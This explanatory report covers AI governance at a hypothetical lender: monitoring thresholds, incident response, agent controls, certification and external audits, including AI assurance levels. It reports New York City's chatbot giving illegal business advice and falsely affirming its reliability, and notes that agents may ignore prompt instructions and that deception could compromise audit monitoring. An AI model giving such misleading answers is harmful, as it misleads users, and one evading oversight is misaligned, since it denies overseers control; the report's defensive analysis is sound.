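Engineers can measure a conflict, but they shouldn't have to settle it alone. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* that organisations cannot delegate these issues to data scientists or engineering teams, and that senior managers are accountable too. Cresswell advises organisations to rank the properties before development begins, with help from developers, users and the people the model will affect. They should then measure the effect of each change on every property.

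The lender's credit committee therefore sets the thresholds and chooses the model. The engineers describe the options in terms a non-specialist can picture, because "30 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants" is harder to ignore than "an accuracy of 0.87 instead of 0.90". Many of those errors harm applicants, who have no seat on the committee, so the lender asks a debt-advice charity for its views before the vote. The ICO's *Data protection by design* similarly suggests consulting the public, civil society organisations, regulators and experts about trade-offs.

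If the committee chooses B, its record might read:

- **Limits:** flip rate no higher than 4%, impact ratio no lower than 0.80. The committee set both before testing.
- **Rejected:** A, with a flip rate of 8%, and C, with a ratio of 0.76.
- **Alternatives tried:** sending A's borderline applicants to loan officers. The flip rate among automatic decisions was still 5%.
- **Cost of the choice:** about 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants than with A.
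- **Objections:** the head of lending preferred A because of its accuracy.
- **Approval:** the chief risk officer signed on behalf of the committee.
- **Review:** in a year, or sooner if A's supplier releases a more consistent version.

People are most likely to leave out the measures on which B did worse. If they do, a later manager may assume that B was the best model on every measure and see no reason to look at A again.

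## Assigning responsibility and monitoring systems in use

The credit committee will review its choice of loan model in a year. Until then, someone has to notice if the model starts to perform badly and have the authority to stop its use.

### Who does what

The lender needs people in four roles:

| Role | At the lender | Job | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Credit risk manager | Answers for the loan system's results and watches its measures | Can switch the system off |
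| Risk or compliance function | Compliance team | Challenges the owner's tests and thresholds | Can demand more evidence and take a dispute to the committee |
| Release committee | Credit committee | Sets thresholds and decides on new systems and major changes | Can refuse a release |
| Internal audit | Audit team | Checks later whether the others did their jobs | Reports to the board |

Banks call a similar arrangement the three lines of defence, with the owner as the first line, the risk function as the second and internal audit as the third.

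An AI system's owner should be a named person with a named deputy. If "the data team" owns a system, everyone on the team can assume somebody else is watching it. Stanford HAI gives the example of a platform that names an owner for a high-risk recommendation system, sets harm thresholds and records who can approve a release.

The other roles exist because a system's owner usually benefits from keeping it running. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans, for example, has a reason to dismiss a bad month as chance. The committee also has to see the test results while it can still refuse to approve the launch, which it probably can't do once marketing has announced the date. A firm with twelve employees can't fill four roles, but it can at least have someone who doesn't report to the owner check the owner's numbers.

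### Where organisations place the responsibility

In the McKinsey survey, information security had primary responsibility for AI governance at 21% of organisations in 2025, risk and compliance at 19%, and dedicated AI roles at 17%. Risk and compliance was up from 13% in 2024 and AI roles from 14%, while data and analytics was down from 17%. The share of organisations where no function had primary responsibility fell from 9% to 5%.

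Each of the three leading choices for monitoring AI systems has advantages. Security teams already watch systems around the clock and know how to shut one down, but they are used to looking for attackers and may not recognise a wrongly refused loan as an incident. Risk and compliance staff are used to applying thresholds and telling managers no, but they may not understand the model well enough to question its tests. A dedicated AI team can have the expertise and see every system in the company, but it often has no authority over the people who run them.

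At a lender, the risk and compliance team is probably best placed to take the main responsibility, with the security team handling alarms outside office hours. Another 5% of organisations give the main responsibility to internal audit or ethics, which is risky if auditors then have to check their own work. The survey covered governance as a whole, so it doesn't show how many systems have an owner or whether those owners can stop them.

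### Staff who think it does not apply to them

An organisation can fill every role and still get very little from the people who build its systems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, workflows and training, and coached staff in using them. The researchers spent about 22 hours in its meetings and working sessions in 2023 and interviewed five people.

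Data scientists mostly ignored the material. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part on data sources, which helped with her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. One team completed them afterwards, only to show clients it had complied. When asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none.

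The researchers suspect that news coverage contributed to this, because it presents AI harm mainly as bias by sex or race. Staff whose project involved neither could conclude that responsible AI didn't apply to them, and so overlook privacy or safety. If they are right, treating responsible AI as bias testing narrows the programme and gives most staff a reason to ignore it. But this is conjecture from a single organisation, where the researchers relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record meetings.

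Nahar and colleagues then tried to get people's attention with stories about their own systems. A language model wrote the stories to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, maintenance software keeps delaying repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee is trapped inside. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms and found five times as many new categories of harm as those who read ordinary stories. The test measured immediate behaviour, so the effect may not last.

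The lender could try this with little effort by asking the team behind the fraud alerts to write half a page about a customer whose account the system freezes on the day the rent is due. The system's owner would then have to say which alarm would have caught the problem and who would have answered the customer's call.

### Monitoring step by step

Tests before launch cover only the conditions that the lender thought of, so it has to keep measuring once the system is in use.

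To monitor the system, the lender first adds to the records it keeps for complaints, which already contain each application, score, decision and model version. It logs later outcomes, including missed payments, complaints and successful appeals. It also logs how often loan officers overrule the system and how long they spend on each file.

Next, the lender chooses which measures to repeat and sets two alarm levels for each. At the warning level, the owner has a week to investigate and write down the cause. At the stop level, loan officers take over the decisions until someone has fixed the fault.

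| Measure | How often | Warning | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with missing or impossible figures | Daily | 2% | 10% |
| Mix of applicants (stability index) | Monthly | 0.10 | None |
| Impact ratio by sex | Monthly | Below 0.80 two months running | Below 0.70 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | Quarterly | Below 87% | Below 83.3% |
| Planted wrong refusals that officers catch | Quarterly | Fewer than 16 of 20 | None |

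The impact ratio warning requires two low months in a row because monthly figures are noisy when the lender handles only about 1,000 applications a month. If the system's true ratio stays at 0.85, the monthly figure will fall below 0.80 by chance about one month in five. If one low month were enough to trigger the warning, there would be at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Requiring two in a row cuts that to about 31%. If the true ratio fell to 0.70, the lender would still get its warning within two months about nine times in ten.

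The more chats the lender checks, the fewer customers a fault is likely to reach before staff find it. Suppose an update makes the chatbot give a false promise in 1% of its 20,000 monthly chats, or nearly seven a day. If staff read 20 random chats a day, they will take five or six days on average to find the first case, and about 37 customers will have received a false promise by then. Reading 100 a day reduces that to about 11.

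Somebody needs authority to switch the system off without asking permission, and shouldn't be penalised for a false alarm. The lender also needs a way to process applications without the system. Assessing 50 applications a day by hand, at half an hour each, takes 25 hours of work, so the lender needs at least four loan officers who still know how to assess an application from scratch.

### The population stability index

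Repayment is the most important measure for the loan system, but lenders have to wait for it. They know the mix of applicants straight away, and often track it with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each of a few bands at two dates. For each band, the lender subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum of these results.

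Suppose the lender divides applicants by their debt relative to income:

| Debt band | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | -0.15 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.0535 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate shift, and anything higher a large one. These thresholds are rules of thumb, like the four-fifths rule, and have no fixed connection to how much harm a shift causes.

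The index doesn't show whether a shift is good or bad. If the shares later moved back from 35, 30 and 35% to 50, 30 and 20%, the index would again be 0.14, although applicants would now have less debt.

The index also misses changes in how people within each band behave. Suppose 83% of low-debt applicants would repay, 72% of medium-debt and 55% of high-debt. The change in the mix lowers the overall repayment rate from 74.1% to 69.9%. If the mix had stayed the same but a recession had cut repayment by 10 points in every band, the overall rate would have dropped to 64.1%, and the index would have been zero. The lender's table therefore has no stop level for the index, and the lender still has to wait for repayment data.

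The result also depends on the bands. If the lender had combined medium and high debt into one band, the same applicants would give an index of 0.09, which counts as little change. The lender should therefore fix the bands before launch. The number of applicants matters too. If the lender calculated the index daily on 50 applications, chance alone would push it above 0.10 on roughly one day in ten.

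### New York City's business chatbot

New York City had an AI policy and collected weekly figures on its chatbot for business owners, but it left the chatbot online for about 22 months after reporters found it giving illegal advice.

The city announced the chatbot and an AI action plan with 37 actions on 16 October 2023. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023) describes the chatbot as a source of "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. The plan included creating a framework for governing AI risks, so the chatbot went live before the city had the framework meant to assess such tools.

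In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It answered that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, although landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases. According to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams admitted the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but defended keeping it online.

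The city added a more prominent warning not to treat its chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the city's chatbot gave different answers after trivial changes in wording. A question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" got a detailed reply, but the same question about a "kid 5 year old" did not. The auditors point out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English, so the chatbot's lack of robustness may also have been unfair.

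The technology office reported an accuracy rate of over 95%. When the auditors recalculated it from the number of questions asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The office divided the negative ratings by all the responses and got about 2.25%, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%, which is probably too high for users in general, since people are more likely to rate an answer that annoys them. With so few ratings, the city needed staff to check a random sample of answers against the law.

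The auditors recommended red-teaming, which means structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. The office disagreed, saying it already did this, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a test from 2023. Two years after launch, the office also had no plans to move the chatbot out of its trial phase.

Budget pressure contributed more than monitoring to the chatbot's closure. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a $12 billion budget gap and listed the "functionally unusable" chatbot among possible savings, saying it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

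Published accounts of the case mention no error rate at which the city would have had to switch off the chatbot. A simple rule would have been enough, such as withdrawing any topic on which the chatbot gave illegal advice until a lawyer had checked the new answers. A bias test would have helped little, because the chatbot could give everyone the same illegal advice.

### Responding to an incident

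Organisations have become less confident about handling AI incidents. Stanford HAI reports that 28% rated their response as excellent in 2024 but 18% did in 2025, while the share answering "needs improvement" rose from 13% to 21%. The share that had experienced an incident stayed at 8%, but half of those had three to five incidents in 2025, up from 30% the year before. Because organisations rated themselves, these ratings don't show whether their responses got worse or more incidents exposed existing weaknesses.

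Suppose staff at the lender discover that the chatbot has been telling customers they can skip a payment free of charge. The plan might be:

1. The owner switches the chatbot off or restores the previous version, and notes the time.
2. Engineers copy the logs before they change anything.
3. Staff search the logs for every customer who received the promise, including those who haven't complained.
4. The lender contacts these customers and cancels any charges. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.
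5. The team finds the cause and adds the failed conversations to the test set.
6. Compliance decides whom else the lender must tell, and by when.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

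Neither law requires the lender to report a chatbot's false promise, because both cover developers of the most powerful models and concern much more serious events. Reports under these laws go to the state, so the lender can't assume that it will hear about an incident at its supplier. The lender should set a deadline in the contract for the supplier to notify it, and run a drill to find out whether it could respond to a warning on a Sunday.

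### When systems act as agents

An agent that makes a mistake may change a customer's record before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer leaves the customer a chance to notice it. In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA, the authority behind AI Verify, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents, and it expanded the guidance in May. The framework separates an agent's action-space (what it can reach and change) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). An agent that can only read files is fairly safe even with a lot of autonomy, while one that can make payments needs tight limits even if it follows a script.

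Singapore's framework for agentic AI has four parts: limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), MDDI's launch statement, stresses that humans remain ultimately accountable. But IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so an organisation has to decide which actions need human approval.

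Dayos, an automation firm in IMDA's case studies, sorts internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. For the next 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. A reviewer audits a selection of the automated work every two weeks.

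This design is sensible, but the case study gives no error rates. The lowest tier also includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person may already have read confidential files.

The lender can sort the work of its payment-date agent in the same way. The agent could eventually move a date by a few days on its own, while a loan officer approves anything that adds interest. The approval step should be part of the software that changes the record, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The lender should also limit how many changes the agent can make in an hour. If a fault corrupts 10 records a minute and staff need half an hour to notice, 300 customers will have the wrong payment date. A cap of 40 changes an hour would reduce that to 20.

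Approval is useful only if the officers read what they approve. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the May version recommends monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. The update also calls for stricter control of changes, since a small change can have large effects in a complicated system. It distinguishes the duties of companies that provide agent platforms from those of companies that build applications on them. The lender should find out which of its suppliers can stop the agent and how to contact them.

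The update also warns that staff may lose the skills to do a job by hand once agents take over entry-level work. Every quarter, the lender could have its officers process one day's payment changes manually and record the time taken and the number of mistakes. If the work takes longer each time, switching the agent off is becoming less realistic, even if its owner has the formal authority to do so.

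## Auditing the organisation and the system

So far, nearly everyone who checks the lender's AI systems has worked for the lender. Customers and regulators have no particular reason to believe its figures, and its own board may have doubts. An audit is a systematic check of evidence against stated criteria by someone who didn't do the work being checked.

### What each kind of audit can establish

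An auditor can examine how an organisation runs its AI work or how a particular system behaves, and can be an employee or an outsider. That gives four combinations:

| | Audit of procedures | Audit of a system |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Whether staff follow the lender's own rules | Whether the owner's test results hold up when a colleague repeats them |
| External auditor | Whether the lender meets a published standard or a law | Whether the system meets stated criteria in tests the lender didn't run |

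Audits of procedures and audits of systems can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. A lender with perfect records may be running a poor model, having tested it carefully, recorded the bad results and decided to use it anyway. A small firm with little paperwork may have an excellent model, though it might not notice if the model got worse.

Internal auditors know the business, can see confidential files and can easily return to check again. But they work for the company, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit on its own too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. External auditors are more credible, but they usually have only days or weeks and rely on the company to show them the relevant evidence. The lender can use internal audits to find problems early and external audits to convince outsiders.

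New York's bias audit law requires an external audit of a system, but only for impact ratios. The city Comptroller's audit of the business chatbot was broader, covering both procedures and the system.

### Getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is an external audit of procedures. The lender has a branch in Ireland, so it might apply to NSAI, the Irish national standards body.

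The lender first has to define the scope. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, explain that a certificate covers an explicit scope, which names the organisation's role and the AI systems included. The lender could include all five of its systems or only the tool that summarises meetings. It could truthfully advertise a certificate either way, so a customer should ask to see the scope first.

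NSAI bases the length of an audit on the number of staff who work with AI. It then adjusts the length for factors such as a regulated sector, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on suppliers. A lender would probably get a longer audit than a furniture shop of the same size.

The process then goes like this:

1. **Stage 1, documents.** The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability, the lender's list of controls. The audit firm Schellman puts this at one or two days. The auditors might notice that the statement still describes the old loan model.
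2. **Stage 2, practice.** The auditors interview staff, watch them work and collect evidence that they do what the documents describe. This usually takes one to three weeks.
3. **Nonconformities.** The auditors report each place where the lender falls short of the standard. Two unsigned releases out of 40 might count as minor, and the lender could answer with a plan to correct the fault. If the lender had never carried out an internal audit, that would be major, and the certifier would have to see the problem fixed before issuing a certificate.
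4. **Decision.** Someone outside the audit team reviews the report and decides.
5. **Surveillance.** The certificate lasts three years. About a year after the decision, and again a year later, the auditors return for a shorter visit. They concentrate on operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and check a sample of the controls. A full audit follows if the lender wants to renew.

The lender should also check that the certifier has accreditation, meaning that a separate body has reviewed its methods and watched it carry out an audit. Schellman describes the confusion after one organisation claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had come out.

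### What certifiers must do, and what a certificate leaves out

Certifiers have rules of their own. ISO/IEC (2025) published them as ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certifiers.

Several of the rules protect the certifier's independence. A certifier can't advise a certification client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. It may point out room for improvement but can't recommend a specific solution.

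Other rules cover auditors' competence. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent auditing experience. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period that runs into 2027, three information security audits are enough, so some early certificates will come from teams whose leader is fairly new to AI.

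The certifier must also ask in advance whether the client will withhold any confidential records, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the management system properly without them, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access.

These rules are sensible, but a certifier that follows them all still doesn't establish that a model is robust or fair. Suppose the auditors read the file on the lender's old rewording test, in which 6% of decisions changed. It includes a memo in which the credit committee accepted that figure for a year while the supplier worked on a fix. The lender has run a test, recorded the result, made a decision and assigned the follow-up, so the auditors may well find no nonconformity, although the system is as sensitive to wording as before.

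The auditors also look at samples of the lender's evidence and don't normally rerun the tests. If the lender releases a new version every month, there could be eleven or twelve releases between two visits. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses the most obvious misuse by requiring each certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The lender can therefore display its certificate but can't use it to label its loan model as certified.

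### Sixty release records

Auditors rarely have time to read everything. Suppose the lender has 600 release records, and each release needed a manager's sign-off. An auditor checks 60 of the records at random and finds a signature on all of them.

By the rule of three, up to about 5% of all the records, or 30, may still lack a sign-off. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 27, because the auditor has already cleared a tenth of the records. To show that fewer than 1% lack a sign-off, the auditor would need to check about 235 records.

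The calculation works only if the auditor picks the records. If the lender's staff fetch 60 files for the auditor, they may bring the tidy ones, perhaps without meaning to.

A random sample can also miss the releases that matter most. If 30 of the 600 were major changes, the sample would contain about three on average. The auditor should check all 30 and sample the rest.

The auditor should compare the release records with the log of the software that puts new versions live, because sampling the records cannot reveal a release that nobody recorded. If the log lists 612 releases and there are only 600 records, 12 releases were never recorded.

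Even if all 600 signatures are genuine, they don't show that the managers had good reason to sign. The auditor therefore takes 20 of the 60 sampled files and checks whether the manager had the test results and whether those results met the thresholds. In 5 of the 20, the manager signed before the results existed. The same fault probably affects between 9% and 49% of all releases, even though every record in the sample was signed.

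### Auditing the loan system itself

An audit of the system needs criteria too, and the lender and the auditor should agree on them before the auditor sees any results. The lender proposes three limits: a flip rate (the share of decisions that change after rewording and typing errors) of at most 4%, an impact ratio of at least 0.80, and a repayment rate of at least 83.3% among approved borrowers. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to set their own measures, not only confirm the ones a company picked. A good auditor would ask why the lender has no limit on wrong refusals.

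Next, the auditor needs access to a test copy of the system, the decision logs and the repayment data, along with the supplier's permission. The copy has to be the version used to assess applicants. To check this, the auditor can rerun 50 recent decisions and compare the scores with those in the log.

Auditors may find little in the logs, and they can't inspect measurements that nobody saved. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. All 85 showed some sign of attention to responsible AI, but their developers did not usually log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries, 118 dealt with fairness. A bank probably keeps better records than a volunteer project.

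The auditor then draws the sample from the live log and repeats the tests. The lender had reported a flip rate of 2%, from 40 changed decisions in 2,000. The auditor rewords 1,000 other applications and finds 35 changes, or 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 4.8%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 times in 100. The lender had used the same language model to reword the applications and to read them, so its tests used the kind of wording the system handled well.

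The auditor can't confirm that the system meets the 4% limit, because the interval extends above it, but hasn't shown that the system fails either. The report should state this, along with the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the reasoning and the recommendations. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded, but not negotiate the conclusions.

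The last step is correction, which people tend to neglect. If the lender changes the system, the auditor should test it again on fresh applications, because engineers who know the 35 failures can fix those and nothing else. The auditor should also state in the report which version it covers and which changes would make it out of date.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Few organisations have been through an outside test of this kind, so Singapore set up trial runs. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, including a bank and a hospital, with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers published four main lessons that May.

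Testers and deployers had to identify the risks that mattered in each case, because general safety benchmarks seldom covered those risks. The lender's chatbot, for instance, could do well on questions about weapons but still tell a customer about a payment holiday that did not exist.

Almost none of the teams already had suitable test data, so they had to create it, often with help from a language model and with experts checking it. A budget that covers only running the tests will therefore be too small.

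Testing the final answers was often not enough either, because many of these applications look up documents before they reply. If the lender's chatbot gives a wrong interest rate, it may have found an old price list or misread the current one, and a tester who sees only the answer can't tell which.

Finally, testers could use language models to grade answers, but only with care and with people checking the grades, because the models can get them wrong. The lender's own grading model, for example, flagged more good conversations than bad ones.

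The 17 organisations volunteered and had no common pass mark, so the pilot can't show how safe such applications usually are. It is better evidence of what makes them hard to test. Singapore followed it in July 2025 with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

In the EU, some checking will be compulsory. Before a provider sells a high-risk system or puts it into use, it must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists this among the international parallels to independent audits. The comparison is a little generous, because many providers will assess themselves:

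| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including credit scoring and hiring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems without such standards, or with only part of them applied | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | Whoever the product's law names, which for many medical devices is a notified body |

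A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The Commission can issue common specifications in place of missing standards. If no harmonised standards on accuracy or robustness are available when the duties begin in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body.

A provider that assesses itself must check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the AI system does too, and that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and, for most listed uses, registers the system in an EU database. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

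The suppliers of the lender's loan model and CV-screening tool can both do this without outside review. A CE mark on the loan model will therefore mean that its supplier has declared it compliant. That declaration has some value, because a provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the supplier will have decided for itself what level of accuracy was "appropriate", so the lender still needs the test results and its own audit.

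There are practical reasons to allow self-assessment. The EU has long used it for ordinary products, and there may not be enough qualified bodies to examine every CV-screening tool in Europe. But a wrong declaration can stand until an authority inspects the system or somebody complains.

### Auditing the leading developers

The lender's chatbot depends on a model from one of a few large developers, whose internal tests nobody at the lender can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* is mainly about these companies. It comes from AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, set up to promote independent audits, together with co-authors from many other organisations. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit:

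| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through its interface, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
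| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and relevant records | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff had followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries.

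Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They stress that the cost figures are very uncertain.

They argue for auditing whole companies mainly because a check of one part can mislead. A developer may protect its public interface well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly guarded. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards that an auditor had tested through the interface.

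The lender would still learn little about its own chatbot from such an audit. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other firms' models, and say those deployments need separate checks.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois has made audits of large developers compulsory through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had wanted the same duty in the California and New York laws, but neither final law included it.

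From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer that size, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires something closer to an audit of procedures, although DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. In the version that the state Senate passed, the auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Catastrophic here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The audit does not cover the duty to report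 safety incidents, which is in a different section, although Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act.

The developer writes the framework and sets its thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with weak limits, as with ISO/IEC 42001. The law also doesn't require the auditor to test a model, though a thorough auditor might want to.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. The lead auditor signs the report, and within 30 days of receiving it the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can black out trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it safely can.

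### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

SB 315 forbids paying an auditor based on the audit's result, and bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. This removes the most obvious incentive, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, because the company that pays it can also replace it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit, and limits on how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that because there are so few leading developers. The more thorough remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator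 or a levy on the whole industry.

There is good evidence for changing who pays auditors, though it comes from another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a trial with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Half kept the normal system, in which each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. A judgement about an AI developer's safety culture is also harder to recheck than a smokestack reading.

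Funding can also raise doubts about the reformers' independence. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible. Disclosing funding is still the right policy, because outsiders can't check anyone's motives.

A lender can't reform the audit market, but its board can choose the auditor instead of leaving that choice to the credit risk manager, and can appoint a different firm every few years.

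### Missing standards and missing auditors

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for the safety of advanced AI. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models.

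This is the strongest of the common objections, at least for now. Without shared criteria, two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree, and the company could hire whichever it preferred. The proposed remedies are accreditation for auditors and a body that inspects their work, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. A first voluntary standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as conflicts of interest and the terms on which evaluators work. MultiState points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. That may be enough time to train auditors but seems short for agreeing on what they should check.

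Detailed standards are also risky, because companies may learn to satisfy the wording while the technology changes. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. This is less of a problem for the lender, since repayment rates and flip rates won't go out of date so quickly.

### Limited access

Developers have legitimate secrets, and some test results could help criminals. SB 315 gives the auditor access to all "reasonably necessary" materials but lets the developer require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices, without taking copies or notes. Companies considering a merger already share sensitive files under similar restrictions, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse an auditor access.

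When a company refuses an auditor's request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. The lender can apply this to its supplier. If the contract gives no right to audit and the supplier won't allow tests on the loan model, the auditor should report that nobody could confirm the model's accuracy, and the credit committee should treat that as a finding.

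### Audits for show

A company can also buy an audit mainly to look responsible, which critics call audit-washing. Papademas and colleagues studied the 24 trust marks then in the OECD's catalogue of tools and found that most concentrated on testing and operation, while few dealt with planning or data collection. They warn that relying on checks at the end can lead to box-ticking that addresses problems from much earlier stages only superficially.

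They propose starting the audit sooner. An auditor who examines the lender's early decisions as well as the finished loan model could ask why a customer who pays three weeks late counts as having failed to repay. If the audit covers only the model, nobody may ask.

Legal risk may also lead developers to prefer audits with a narrow scope and mild wording. Cooley warns that a report that exposes weaknesses may become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every report state its scope, exclusions and level of assurance, and that the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair.

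The lender can do the same on one page. If it announces only that its AI is "independently audited", a reader can't tell whether the auditor spent two days reviewing its policy for meeting summaries or three weeks testing its loan model.

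## Judging whether governance reduces harm

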